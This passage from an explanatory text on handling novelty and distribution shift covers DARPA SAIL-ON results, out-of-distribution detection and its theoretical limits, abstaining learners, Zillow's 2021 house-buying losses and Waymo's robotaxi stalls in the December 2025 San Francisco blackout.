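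An independent evaluator ran the agent against three baseline players. The table compares it with the best competing team in the programme.

| Change to the game | Novelty detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| New classes of object or action, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| New classes, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| New classes, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
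| Changed attributes, such as rents, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Changed attributes, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed layout or colour sets, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Changed layout, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Changed layout, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent was good at detecting changes in quantities it already tracked. It missed more than half of the new classes of object or action, probably because its formula could not represent them. In the hard version, it won 29% of games, barely more than the 25% that four equal players would each win. The competitor's performance dropped less in that version, even though it detected the novelty half as often.

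By contrast, after a hard change of layout, the agent detected the novelty in only a third of trials but won more games than in normal play. Presumably its formula used the new positions on the board whether or not the agent had reported a change. The detection figures are rough, since percentages such as 3.33% suggest only about 30 trials per row.

*NovPhy* (2023) tested people and AI agents on the Angry Birds-style game, with eight novelties in each of five kinds of physical task. People reached more than 80% in most of the 40 combinations, and Holder and colleagues report that they still did better than the agents. In some combinations, players who took longer to notice the change adapted less well.

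The programme's general lessons match the results in the Monopoly table. Holder and colleagues, who include DARPA staff and programme participants, write that recovery did not depend directly on detecting the novelty accurately. Some agents never adapted but did well because their methods didn't rely on whatever had changed. Agents that could describe a novelty in detail did not do significantly better for it, and nobody found a way to measure beforehand how hard a novelty would be. Holder and colleagues also concede that outside reviewers will find the results difficult to verify because the tests required keeping the novelties secret.

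In a separate military scenario, described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent could earn partial credit by aborting the mission. It scored 1 for destroying the target, 0 for losing friendly forces or running out of time, and 0.5 if it detected the novelty but understood it only well enough to justify aborting.

These surprises were closer to grey swans than to black ones. The developers knew that a change was coming, and by the end of the programme their agents had to handle all eight types of novelty. The evaluators kept only the specific instances secret. They also chose how often novelties occurred, so the trials don't show how common novelties are elsewhere.

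### Scoring a single input

A SAIL-ON agent could gather evidence over many games, much as a change detector gathers it over many patients. A system that has to act on a single X-ray or camera image can't wait for more inputs. Out-of-distribution detection tries to judge from one input whether it came from a different source than the training data. The detector computes a score for the input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold.

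The simplest score is a classifier's confidence. The network gives each class c a raw number z(c), then converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(c) = e^z(c) / (sum of e^z over all classes).

The score is the largest of these probabilities. If a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks produces the numbers 5, 1 and 0, its confidence is 98%. If it produces 2, 1.5 and 1, its confidence is 51%, and a detector with a threshold of 80% would flag the image.

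Another score uses the network's features, the list of numbers into which it condenses an image just before choosing a class. Developers calculate the average feature list μ(c) for each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For a new image with features v, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is

(v − μ(c)) Σ⁻¹ (v − μ(c))ᵀ.

With only one feature, this is the image's distance from the class average, measured in standard deviations and then squared. The detector flags images that are far from every class.

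A third score comes from a generative model, which learns a probability density p(x) for images rather than learning to label them. The detector flags images with a low density, or likelihood.

Researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen inside input as more familiar than a randomly chosen outside one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. A more practical measure is how many outside inputs pass when the threshold is set to let through 95% of inside inputs.

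Neither measure accounts for how rare outside inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 comes from outside, and at that threshold the detector misses 60% of outside inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million inputs, it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 49,950, so about one alarm in 126 is right.

### Why foreign images can look more likely

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that likelihood, seemingly the most principled score for detecting novelty, can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. The models seemed to have captured low-level pixel statistics more than the content of the pictures.

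Part of the explanation is that a region with high density can still be improbable if it is tiny. Take 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all of them are 0, about 10^217 times higher than at a typical sample, yet practically no sample falls near that point. A likelihood threshold would therefore accept an input of 1,000 zeros, although nothing in the training data looks like it.

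Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that even a perfect model of the training data provides only half of the information needed to judge whether x comes from outside that data's distribution. That requires comparing x's probability under the outside distribution with its probability under the inside one, and p(x) is only the inside probability. In their example, the inside data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the outside data follow one centred on 2. The model that fits the inside data best is also centred on 0, and it gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives 0.92, because it assigns lower probability to points further right, where the outside data happen to be. If the outside data had been on the left, the same model would have done worse than chance.

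The other two scores have a similar problem. Classifier confidence measures how sure the network is of which known label to assign, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. A novel input can receive a confident label and produce ordinary features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

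Conversely, ordinary inputs can be ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, so a classifier rightly gives them low confidence. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images outside those classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of images from the 1,000 classes, confidence-type scores also accepted more than 60% of outside images on average across 14 networks trained on ImageNet.

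Common remedies only partly helped. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines and added an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice. Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outside images improved detection of unfamiliar images on most benchmarks but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Larger networks did better, but any score based on even the largest network's features would still have an error of over 5%.

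Some of the failures in the critique may be harmless. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another left more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, unflagged. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so the model's confident answers could well be correct. Li and colleagues themselves argue that developers often need a model that handles a mild change more than one that flags it.

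### When no detector can work

A better score might avoid some of these errors, but there are limits for any method that learns from inside data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several, extending a conference paper of 2022. In their setting, an algorithm receives n labelled inside examples and chooses a rule h from a fixed set of rules. The rule has to classify inside inputs and flag outside ones. If a fraction α of later inputs come from outside, its risk, or average loss, is

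R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

Detection is learnable over a collection of situations if a single algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule as n grows, and the same bound on the gap holds in every situation. The algorithm doesn't know α or the outside distribution.

Learnability then requires that, for every α,

min R = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

where each minimum runs over all the available rules. In other words, being as good as possible at one job must not prevent a rule from being as good as possible at the other. This fails when inside and outside inputs overlap. Suppose inside inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and outside inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. Accepting everything makes no mistakes on inside inputs, and flagging everything makes none on outside inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. Yet with α = 0.5, every rule gets at least a quarter of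 all inputs wrong, because it has to treat those between 0.5 and 1 one way or the other. The best treatment depends on α. If outsiders are rare the rule should accept that region, and if they are common it should flag it, but the training data are identical in both cases.

Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn detection over all possible situations, because these include overlaps like this. The only exception is the trivial case where the set of rules offers just one way to divide inside from outside.

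Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable for sets of rules with limited flexibility, under mild conditions that ordinary neural networks meet when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that no algorithm can succeed in all situations without overlap, even if it may use any rule and take as many samples as it likes in each situation, because infinitely many pairs of inside and outside distributions fit any finite sample.

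Detection becomes possible under further restrictions:

- If the number of possible inputs is finite and there is no overlap, a sufficiently flexible set of rules suffices. Digital images meet the first condition in principle, but a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7,398 forms, so this offers little practical comfort.
- If only finitely many inside distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, some rule is nearly optimal both on the inside data and on every outside distribution that might accompany it.
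- If outside inputs always lie more than a known distance τ from inside ones, the algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest.
- If there is no overlap and either the inside or the outside densities vary smoothly enough, a variant of the same method works.

Under the distance rule, a guarantee can require an enormous number of training examples. In 20 dimensions, covering a cube with sides of length 10τ takes more than 10^20 balls of radius τ, each centred on a training example.

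Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because benchmark data have convenient properties, such as a clear separation. That is plausible, but it gives little reason to expect detectors to work on an outside distribution that nobody has thought of. However, the theorems do not imply that black swans are unavoidable, since a system may handle a foreign input correctly without recognising it as foreign.

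### Abstaining with unlabelled data from the new setting

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses that difference. Its algorithm is designed to avoid mistakes and may accept any foreign input it can classify. It also receives a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. In one of the paper's examples, the operators of a lung-scan classifier trained before COVID-19 could collect the new scans long before anyone had diagnosed them all.

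The algorithm, called Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. Because the training data don't strongly favor either classifier, the algorithm abstains on inputs where the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

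Suppose an input is positive if it lies within some unknown interval. The training data have positives from 3 to 7 and negatives below 1 and above 9. Intervals that fit these data can give different labels to inputs between 1 and 3 and between 7 and 9, so the algorithm abstains on new inputs there if there are enough of them.

With P for the training distribution and Q for the new one, the guarantee is that, with high probability,

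(share of P on which it abstains) + (share of Q that it accepts and gets wrong) ≤ ε.

This holds for any P and Q, even though Fang and colleagues proved that no universal detector exists. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the algorithm abstains on Q, and if the new inputs are completely different, it may abstain on all of them. The error rate is also measured over all new inputs, so if ε is 1% and the algorithm accepts only 1% of them, every answer could be wrong.

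The unlabelled batch is essential because a spammer who finds one image that fools a filter can send it a million times, and a detector that processes one image at a time cannot detect the repetition. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and then mixed in capitals. They used the simplest version of a variant that ignores the labels, and it abstained mostly on the capitals and remained accurate on the rest.

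The method assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same and that some classifier of the chosen type is always right. If the best classifier errs on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions much below √η, so an η of 1% can mean a total on the order of 10%. The method also needs more data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error falls with the number of examples n as √(d/n) instead of d/n, where d measures the flexibility of the classifiers. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is 1% instead of 0.01%.

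Abstaining also has a downside, for instance when a doctor then has to read the scan. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) therefore presents a method that sets a probability of abstaining for each input to minimise the largest loss consistent with the available data.

### Certifying accuracy or raising an alarm

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best classifier for any labelled data, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple types of classifier. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for a guarantee that could be achieved in reasonable computing time. Their learner gets the same data as Rejectron but accepts or rejects the whole batch of new inputs. If it accepts, it returns a classifier that must have an error of at most ε in the new setting. Otherwise, it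 raises an alarm. It must accept, with high probability, if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old.

The basic method compares the moments of the old and new inputs, meaning the averages of single features, of products of two features, and so on up to products of k. If any differ noticeably, the learner raises an alarm. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and predicts with the polynomial's sign. This works if polynomials of that degree can bound the true rule closely from above and below, because matching moments then guarantee that low error on the training data carries over to the new inputs. With 100 features, there are about 5,150 moments up to k = 2, but 47 trillion up to k = 10.

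The method assumes nothing about the new inputs, but the training inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training inputs, a learner that judges whole batches can be converted efficiently into one that abstains on individual inputs. The two problems are therefore equally hard. Researchers believe that, without such assumptions, neither can be solved efficiently for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as many credit scores do. Klivans and colleagues get around this by letting the learner ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the new batch.

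Progress has been fast for methods that make assumptions about the training inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gave the first provably efficient method of this kind for neural networks. The strongest version covers networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than those in a hospital or a car. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made it faster to abstain on individual inputs. For rules that combine a fixed number of halfspaces, it gave the first method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of features.

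They also addressed a practical weakness of the original definition, which lets a learner raise an alarm at any difference between the old and new inputs, however slight. Their learner can be made to accept whenever the two are sufficiently close. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) calls such algorithms "self-certifying" because they check whether their own assumptions hold.

One assumption remains beyond any such check. Let λ be the smallest total error that a single rule of the chosen type can achieve, adding its error on the old data to its error on the new. If the same rule is right in both settings, λ is zero. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the sharpest guarantee so far in terms of λ. For a classifier h and every candidate rule f, the learner checks that h disagrees with f on the new inputs no more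 often than f is wrong on the training data, up to a small margin ε. It needs no new labels for this. Since h can be wrong on a new input only if it disagrees with f or f is wrong there,

error of h on new data ≤ (error of f on old data) + (error of f on new data) + ε.

With the best f, the bound is λ + ε. The earlier standard guarantee also added the lowest achievable training error. If nothing has changed and the best rule errs on 5% of cases, λ is 10%, so the old bound is 15% plus ε and the new one is 10% plus ε.

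But λ depends on the new labels, and Stavropoulos notes that, in general, nobody can estimate it without them. If the cause of patients' fevers changes but nothing else does, as in the sepsis example, the learner accepts. Its bound is still correct, but λ has grown, and the hospital can't tell by how much until it has diagnosed some of the new patients.

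## Zillow's house-buying model in 2021

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, used a model to price the houses it bought. It could check those prices only when it resold the houses months later. In the second half of 2021, it bought more than 18,000 houses, many of them for more than it could expect to get back.

### How Zillow Offers priced and bought homes

Zillow earned its money from advertising and referral fees until April 2018, when it announced that it would also buy, renovate and resell houses through a new business called Zillow Offers. Companies in this trade are known as iBuyers, short for "instant buyers", and the oldest, Opendoor, had started in 2014. According to the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), from a lawsuit over the collapse, an analyst entered a home's details in a spreadsheet, an algorithm calculated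 a price, and Zillow subtracted the expected cost of repairs before making its final offer.

Each offer depended on a price forecast because Zillow would resell the house later. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business needed accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead (Zillow, 2021). The company had concluded from simulations on historical data that it could keep its average profit or loss per home within two percentage points of breaking even.

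In early 2021, house prices rose faster than the model predicted. Zillow's offers were too low, so it made a good profit on each home but bought only 1,856 in the first quarter, well short of its target. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said on the call that the company then decided to buy faster. It bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. Prices kept rising in the second half of the year, but much more slowly. Zillow had made an average of 5.76% per home, before interest, in the second quarter, but it expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth.

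On 18 October, the company confirmed that it would sign no new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. On 2 November, it announced that it would close its house-buying business. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, and planned to cut about 25% of its jobs (Zillow, 2021). It had more than 6,400 employees (Michigan Public, 2021), so the cut meant about 1,600 jobs. In the third quarter, Zillow had sold only 3,032 homes, fewer than a third of the number it bought (Michigan Public, 2021).

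### Which offers sellers accept

A pricing model can be right on average over all homes and still lose money on the homes its owner buys. Suppose the errors in a company's offers follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation σ of 5%. Half the offers are too high and half are too low. If homeowners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that, the company buys only the houses it has overvalued. The average error on those purchases is

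σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ,

or about 4%. The offers that were too low would have balanced the ones that were too high, but the sellers refused them.

Economists call a version of this effect the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers described it in 1971, after noticing that the oil companies that won auctions for drilling rights tended to be those that had overestimated how much oil was there.

A company can protect itself by reducing every offer, but it then buys fewer homes. If it changes every offer by a percentage a, sellers accept a share Φ(a/σ) of them, and the average overpayment is

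a + σ × φ(a/σ) / Φ(a/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it.

| Change to every offer | Share of offers accepted | Average overpayment | Total overpaid per 100 offers, in average home prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.4% | 10% | 2.4% | 0.2 |
| None | 50% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| +4% | 79% | 5.8% | 4.6 |
| +7% | 92% | 7.8% | 7.2 |

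Even when the company bids so low that only one owner in ten accepts, it overpays that owner. Raising every offer by 7% nearly doubles both the number of purchases and the overpayment on each, so the total overpayment becomes 3.6 times as large.

Real sellers are less well informed, and some will take a low price for a quick, certain sale, so an iBuyer can make a profit. On the call, Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offer. That figure alone doesn't show how badly selection hurt the company, because the harm depends on why the other 90% refused.

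Accuracy tests that cover all homes don't reveal the problem, because the average error across all homes is zero. The company has to measure its errors on completed purchases instead. A correction based on those errors is valid only while the spread of the model's errors stays the same. If a more volatile market raises the standard deviation from 5% to 8%, the average overpayment rises from 4% to 6.4%, although the model is still unbiased over all homes.

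### What slower price growth adds

Suppose the company also expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month and plans to resell after four months, for a total rise of 6.1%. If growth falls to 0.5% a month just after the purchase, prices rise by only 2.0%, and the house sells for 3.9% less than the company expected. Adding the 4% from selection brings the gap to about 8%, before the costs of renovating, holding and selling the house.

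If homeowners notice the slowdown before the model's estimates reflect it, they see every offer as about 4% too high. They then accept 79% of offers instead of 50% (third row of the table). The average overpayment is 5.8%, which is less than 8%, but the company buys so many more houses that it loses more in total.

As a result, Zillow made money on a small number of homes when its forecasts were too low and lost money on a large number when they were too high. It expected to lose between $544 million and $569 million on its houses in the two quarters, or about $30,000 for each of the 18,274 homes it bought in that half-year. Zillow was reportedly seeking about $2.8 billion for 7,000 of its homes, or $400,000 each, so the loss was between 7% and 8% of the price. This matches the example partly by luck, because the write-down also includes selling costs and some of the homes had already sold.

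### Did managers override the model?

*Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises the investors' account of how Zillow sped up its buying. Under Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with competitors, the company allegedly added "overlays" of up to 7% to the prices its algorithm calculated. They say it also paid contractors less and gave them smaller jobs, so many turned work down and unrenovated houses piled up.

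The complaint relies on press reports and anonymous former employees. One former employee said that the first overlay, around the end of May 2021, raised offers by about 4% on average, and that the total had reached 7% or 8% by July. Another, who calculated offers, said that from March a fixed amount that he couldn't change was added to his figures. He believed it reflected the machine learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, but he could give no specific basis for that.

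If he was right, the overlay was at least partly a forecast. In the spring, when the model was underestimating price growth, adding 4% may have brought offers closer to what the homes were worth. The same 4% became an overpayment once growth slowed. The first former employee thought Zillow had left the overlay in place even after the company was on course to meet its buying target.

Zillow denied fraud. In its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), its lawyers maintain that the company did improve its pricing models and later found that the improvements weren't enough to make the business viable. The district court let the investors sue as a group in August 2024, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026), published on 28 October, reports that the company agreed to settle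 about three weeks after the Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal. Zillow admitted no wrongdoing, and a judge still has to approve the deal. No trial has tested the claims about overlays, but Parker's remark on the earnings call confirms that the faster buying was deliberate.

### A regime break, a selection effect or a decision to buy faster

Barton's explanation on the call was closest to describing a regime break. He listed a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market, then a rise in prices "at a rate that was without precedent". Parker added that the swings had been far outside the expected normal distribution.

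But the model erred in one direction in the spring and in the other by the autumn, which looks more like a volatile market than a lasting change. When an analyst noted that house price indexes were still rising and asked whether the problem was the forecasts or actual prices, Barton answered "forecasting volatility". Three months later, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling its remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had expected, which would have been unlikely if the market had collapsed.

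Opendoor's results also suggest that the slowdown alone was not enough to cause Zillow's losses. Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes in the third quarter of 2021, over 50% more than Zillow, and took no write-down on a similar scale. Its gross profit for the whole of 2021 was about 9% of revenue, though it still made a net loss of $662 million. Opendoor had priced its homes well enough to get through that year's mild slowdown, but the larger shock of 2022 hurt it badly, as mortgage rates more than doubled and prices fell in many of its markets. Its gross profit dropped to about 4% of revenue and its net loss grew to $1.4 billion, of which $928 million came in the third quarter.

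Selection can't be the whole explanation either, because sellers could also refuse low offers in the second quarter, when Zillow made 5.76% per home. The profit margin built into its offers, helped by rising prices, must have more than covered the losses from selection then.

The decision to buy faster best explains the size of the loss. If Zillow had kept buying 1,856 homes a quarter and lost the same $30,000 on each, it would have lost about $110 million in the second half of 2021, a fifth of what it expected to lose. It would probably also have lost less per home, because it would not have needed to raise its offers. The slowdown determined when the losses came, and selection left the company with the houses it had priced worst.

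### The warnings and what limited the loss

Barton said Zillow could have blamed black swans, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to assume such events would not happen again. The literature on the winner's curse already described this kind of failure, and Zillow's target of staying within two points of breaking even shows that it had considered pricing errors. According to Zillow's reply brief, analysts had publicly noted its forecasting trouble seven times before, without moving the share price. For Zillow's managers, a loss of this kind was a grey swan at most, although its size surprised them.

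Zillow could have estimated the cost of selection from its own resales, but the chance of a slowdown was much harder to estimate. Even in November 2021, the forecasts for 2022 house prices that Fortune (2021) collected ranged from a fall of 2.5% to a rise of 16%, a difference of $74,000 on a $400,000 house. Zillow's own forecast was a rise of 13.6%.

Zillow would have been slow to detect a change from resale prices, because they arrived months after the purchases. Acceptances come much sooner. In the example above, a rise in the share of accepted offers from 50% to 79% means that offers have become 4% too generous, and a company making hundreds of offers a week would notice the rise almost at once. According to the complaint, Zillow had a daily dashboard of offers made and accepted, but used it to track progress towards buying targets. A jump in acceptances therefore looked like good news.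 The signal would have been ambiguous anyway, because strong demand for quick sales also raises acceptances. Zillow told investors that growing demand was one reason for its higher volume.

Some staff reportedly saw, without any statistics, that Zillow was paying too much for houses. They complained in meetings and on the company's internal chat, and were told that the model was working as intended. The backlog of unrenovated houses was visible by July. By 11 October, a week before Zillow stopped signing contracts, Lambert (2021), in *Where Zillow says home prices are headed in 2022*, was reporting more homes for sale and far fewer bidding wars.

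Zillow's purchases continued after it decided to stop, and it bought another 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter, most of them under contracts it had signed earlier. The houses kept most of their value, and much of the money Zillow lost on them went to the homeowners who had accepted its offers. The company could absorb the losses because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments and a profitable website business. But Barton told analysts he thought the business needed to grow to 10 or 20 times its size to be competitive, and that the risk at that size would have been unacceptable.

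## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross a dark junction, but some of them stopped first and waited for a person to confirm that it was safe. By early evening, the people answering these requests could not keep up.

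### The afternoon of 20 December

Waymo (2026) described the blackout in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The company designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and stays stopped until it gets an answer.

The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and Waymo reports no notable problems for the next few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stayed at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

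Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the outage area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and from which, by the commission's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo knew of 62 cases in which roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve the car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

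Waymo says some of the stops did not happen at dark signals, because the cars were stuck in traffic or reacting to erratic drivers. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the outage, Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

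These totals don't show how long the stops lasted, because each stop counts once whether it lasted two minutes or 40. Waymo was slow to release even the totals. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that on 9 January, a Waymo representative declined to give the regulator the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets.

The city's own account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor,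 Daniel Lurie, eventually texted Waymo's chief executive himself.

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation surge | Waymo |
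| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their units | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports than at any other time of the day | SFMTA |

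Waymo and the city disagree about the early afternoon. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing that trouble with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. Both accounts could be right, because a single stopped car can block a fire engine even when there is no backlog. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city's records show at least four.

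The city admits that its staff keep records to dispatch help, not to measure Waymo's effects, and that it is hard to separate the harm done by stalled cars from the harm done by the blackout. Calls to 911 rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. The late ambulance is the clearest case of harm, although the filing does not include the patient's outcome.

### One group of people behind every car

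Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once.

KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars. That can be enough if cars need help at different times.

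The numbers in this example are invented, since Waymo has not published its request rates. If each request takes an operator 70 seconds, 70 operators can answer 60 requests a minute. Suppose ordinary driving across the country produces 46 requests a minute, and 800 cars in a blackout add another 20. Operators then receive 66 requests a minute and answer 60, so the backlog grows by six a minute. After 55 minutes, 330 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits 330/60 = 5.5 minutes.

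In general, if λ requests arrive each minute and operators can answer only μ, the wait for a newcomer after t minutes is

(λ − μ) × t / μ.

In the example, the wait reaches two minutes after 20 minutes of overload. From then on, every car that requests help stops long enough for the regulator to count the stop.

If only 400 cars were in the blackout, there would be 56 requests a minute. The usual queueing formula for randomly timed requests gives an average wait of less than 15 seconds, however long the blackout lasts. With 18% more requests, or 66 a minute, the wait grows to minutes and keeps getting longer.

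A company can therefore get through several blackouts with a small fleet without learning how a larger one will cope. Waymo says in its blog post that it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. But Waymo was on course to provide more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as the year before. Waymo had caused a regime break by growing, and its experience of earlier outages was now a poor guide to the next one.

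A backlog also takes time to clear. If requests in the example fell from 66 to 56 a minute, operators would reduce the backlog by only four requests a minute and need another 82 minutes to clear it. Suspending the service does not stop the requests at once, because cars may have to cross more dark signals on the way to a depot. This may be why the city received the most reports after Waymo suspended its service.

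The law professor Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poorly managed queue can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others. Operators may need to free these cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

The blackout caused a common-cause failure, like the surge in sepsis alerts across four hospital systems in 2020. Any plan that tolerates a few failures among many units, including many copies of one AI model, depends on how independent the failures are. Suppose a company runs 800 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight need help at once, and the chance that more than 30 do at any given moment is less than one in two billion. Now suppose that for one hour every 11 years or so, a blackout raises each car's need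 for help to 10% of the time. About 80 cars then need help at once, and a company that ignored blackouts would underestimate the overall chance of exceeding 30 by a factor of over 20,000.

### What miles without an accident can show

Robotaxi companies often support their safety claims with the number of miles their cars have driven. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens at a rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without such an accident is

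e^(−rn).

If r were 3/n, this chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. A company that has driven n miles without an accident can therefore be 95% confident that its accident rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10^−8)) without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this figure well known in 2016. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

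In its blog post about the blackout, Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of driverless experience. Even with no deaths, that distance would only show that the death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the American average. A company can estimate the rate of more common accidents after far fewer miles. According to KQED, Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco.

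### Estimating the chance of something new

The rule of three only works for a kind of event that someone has thought to count. A company might also want to know how likely the next event is to be of a kind it has never seen. The total probability of all such unseen kinds is called the missing mass, and there is a surprisingly simple way to estimate it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If a record contains N observations, and N₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

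missing mass ≈ N₁/N.

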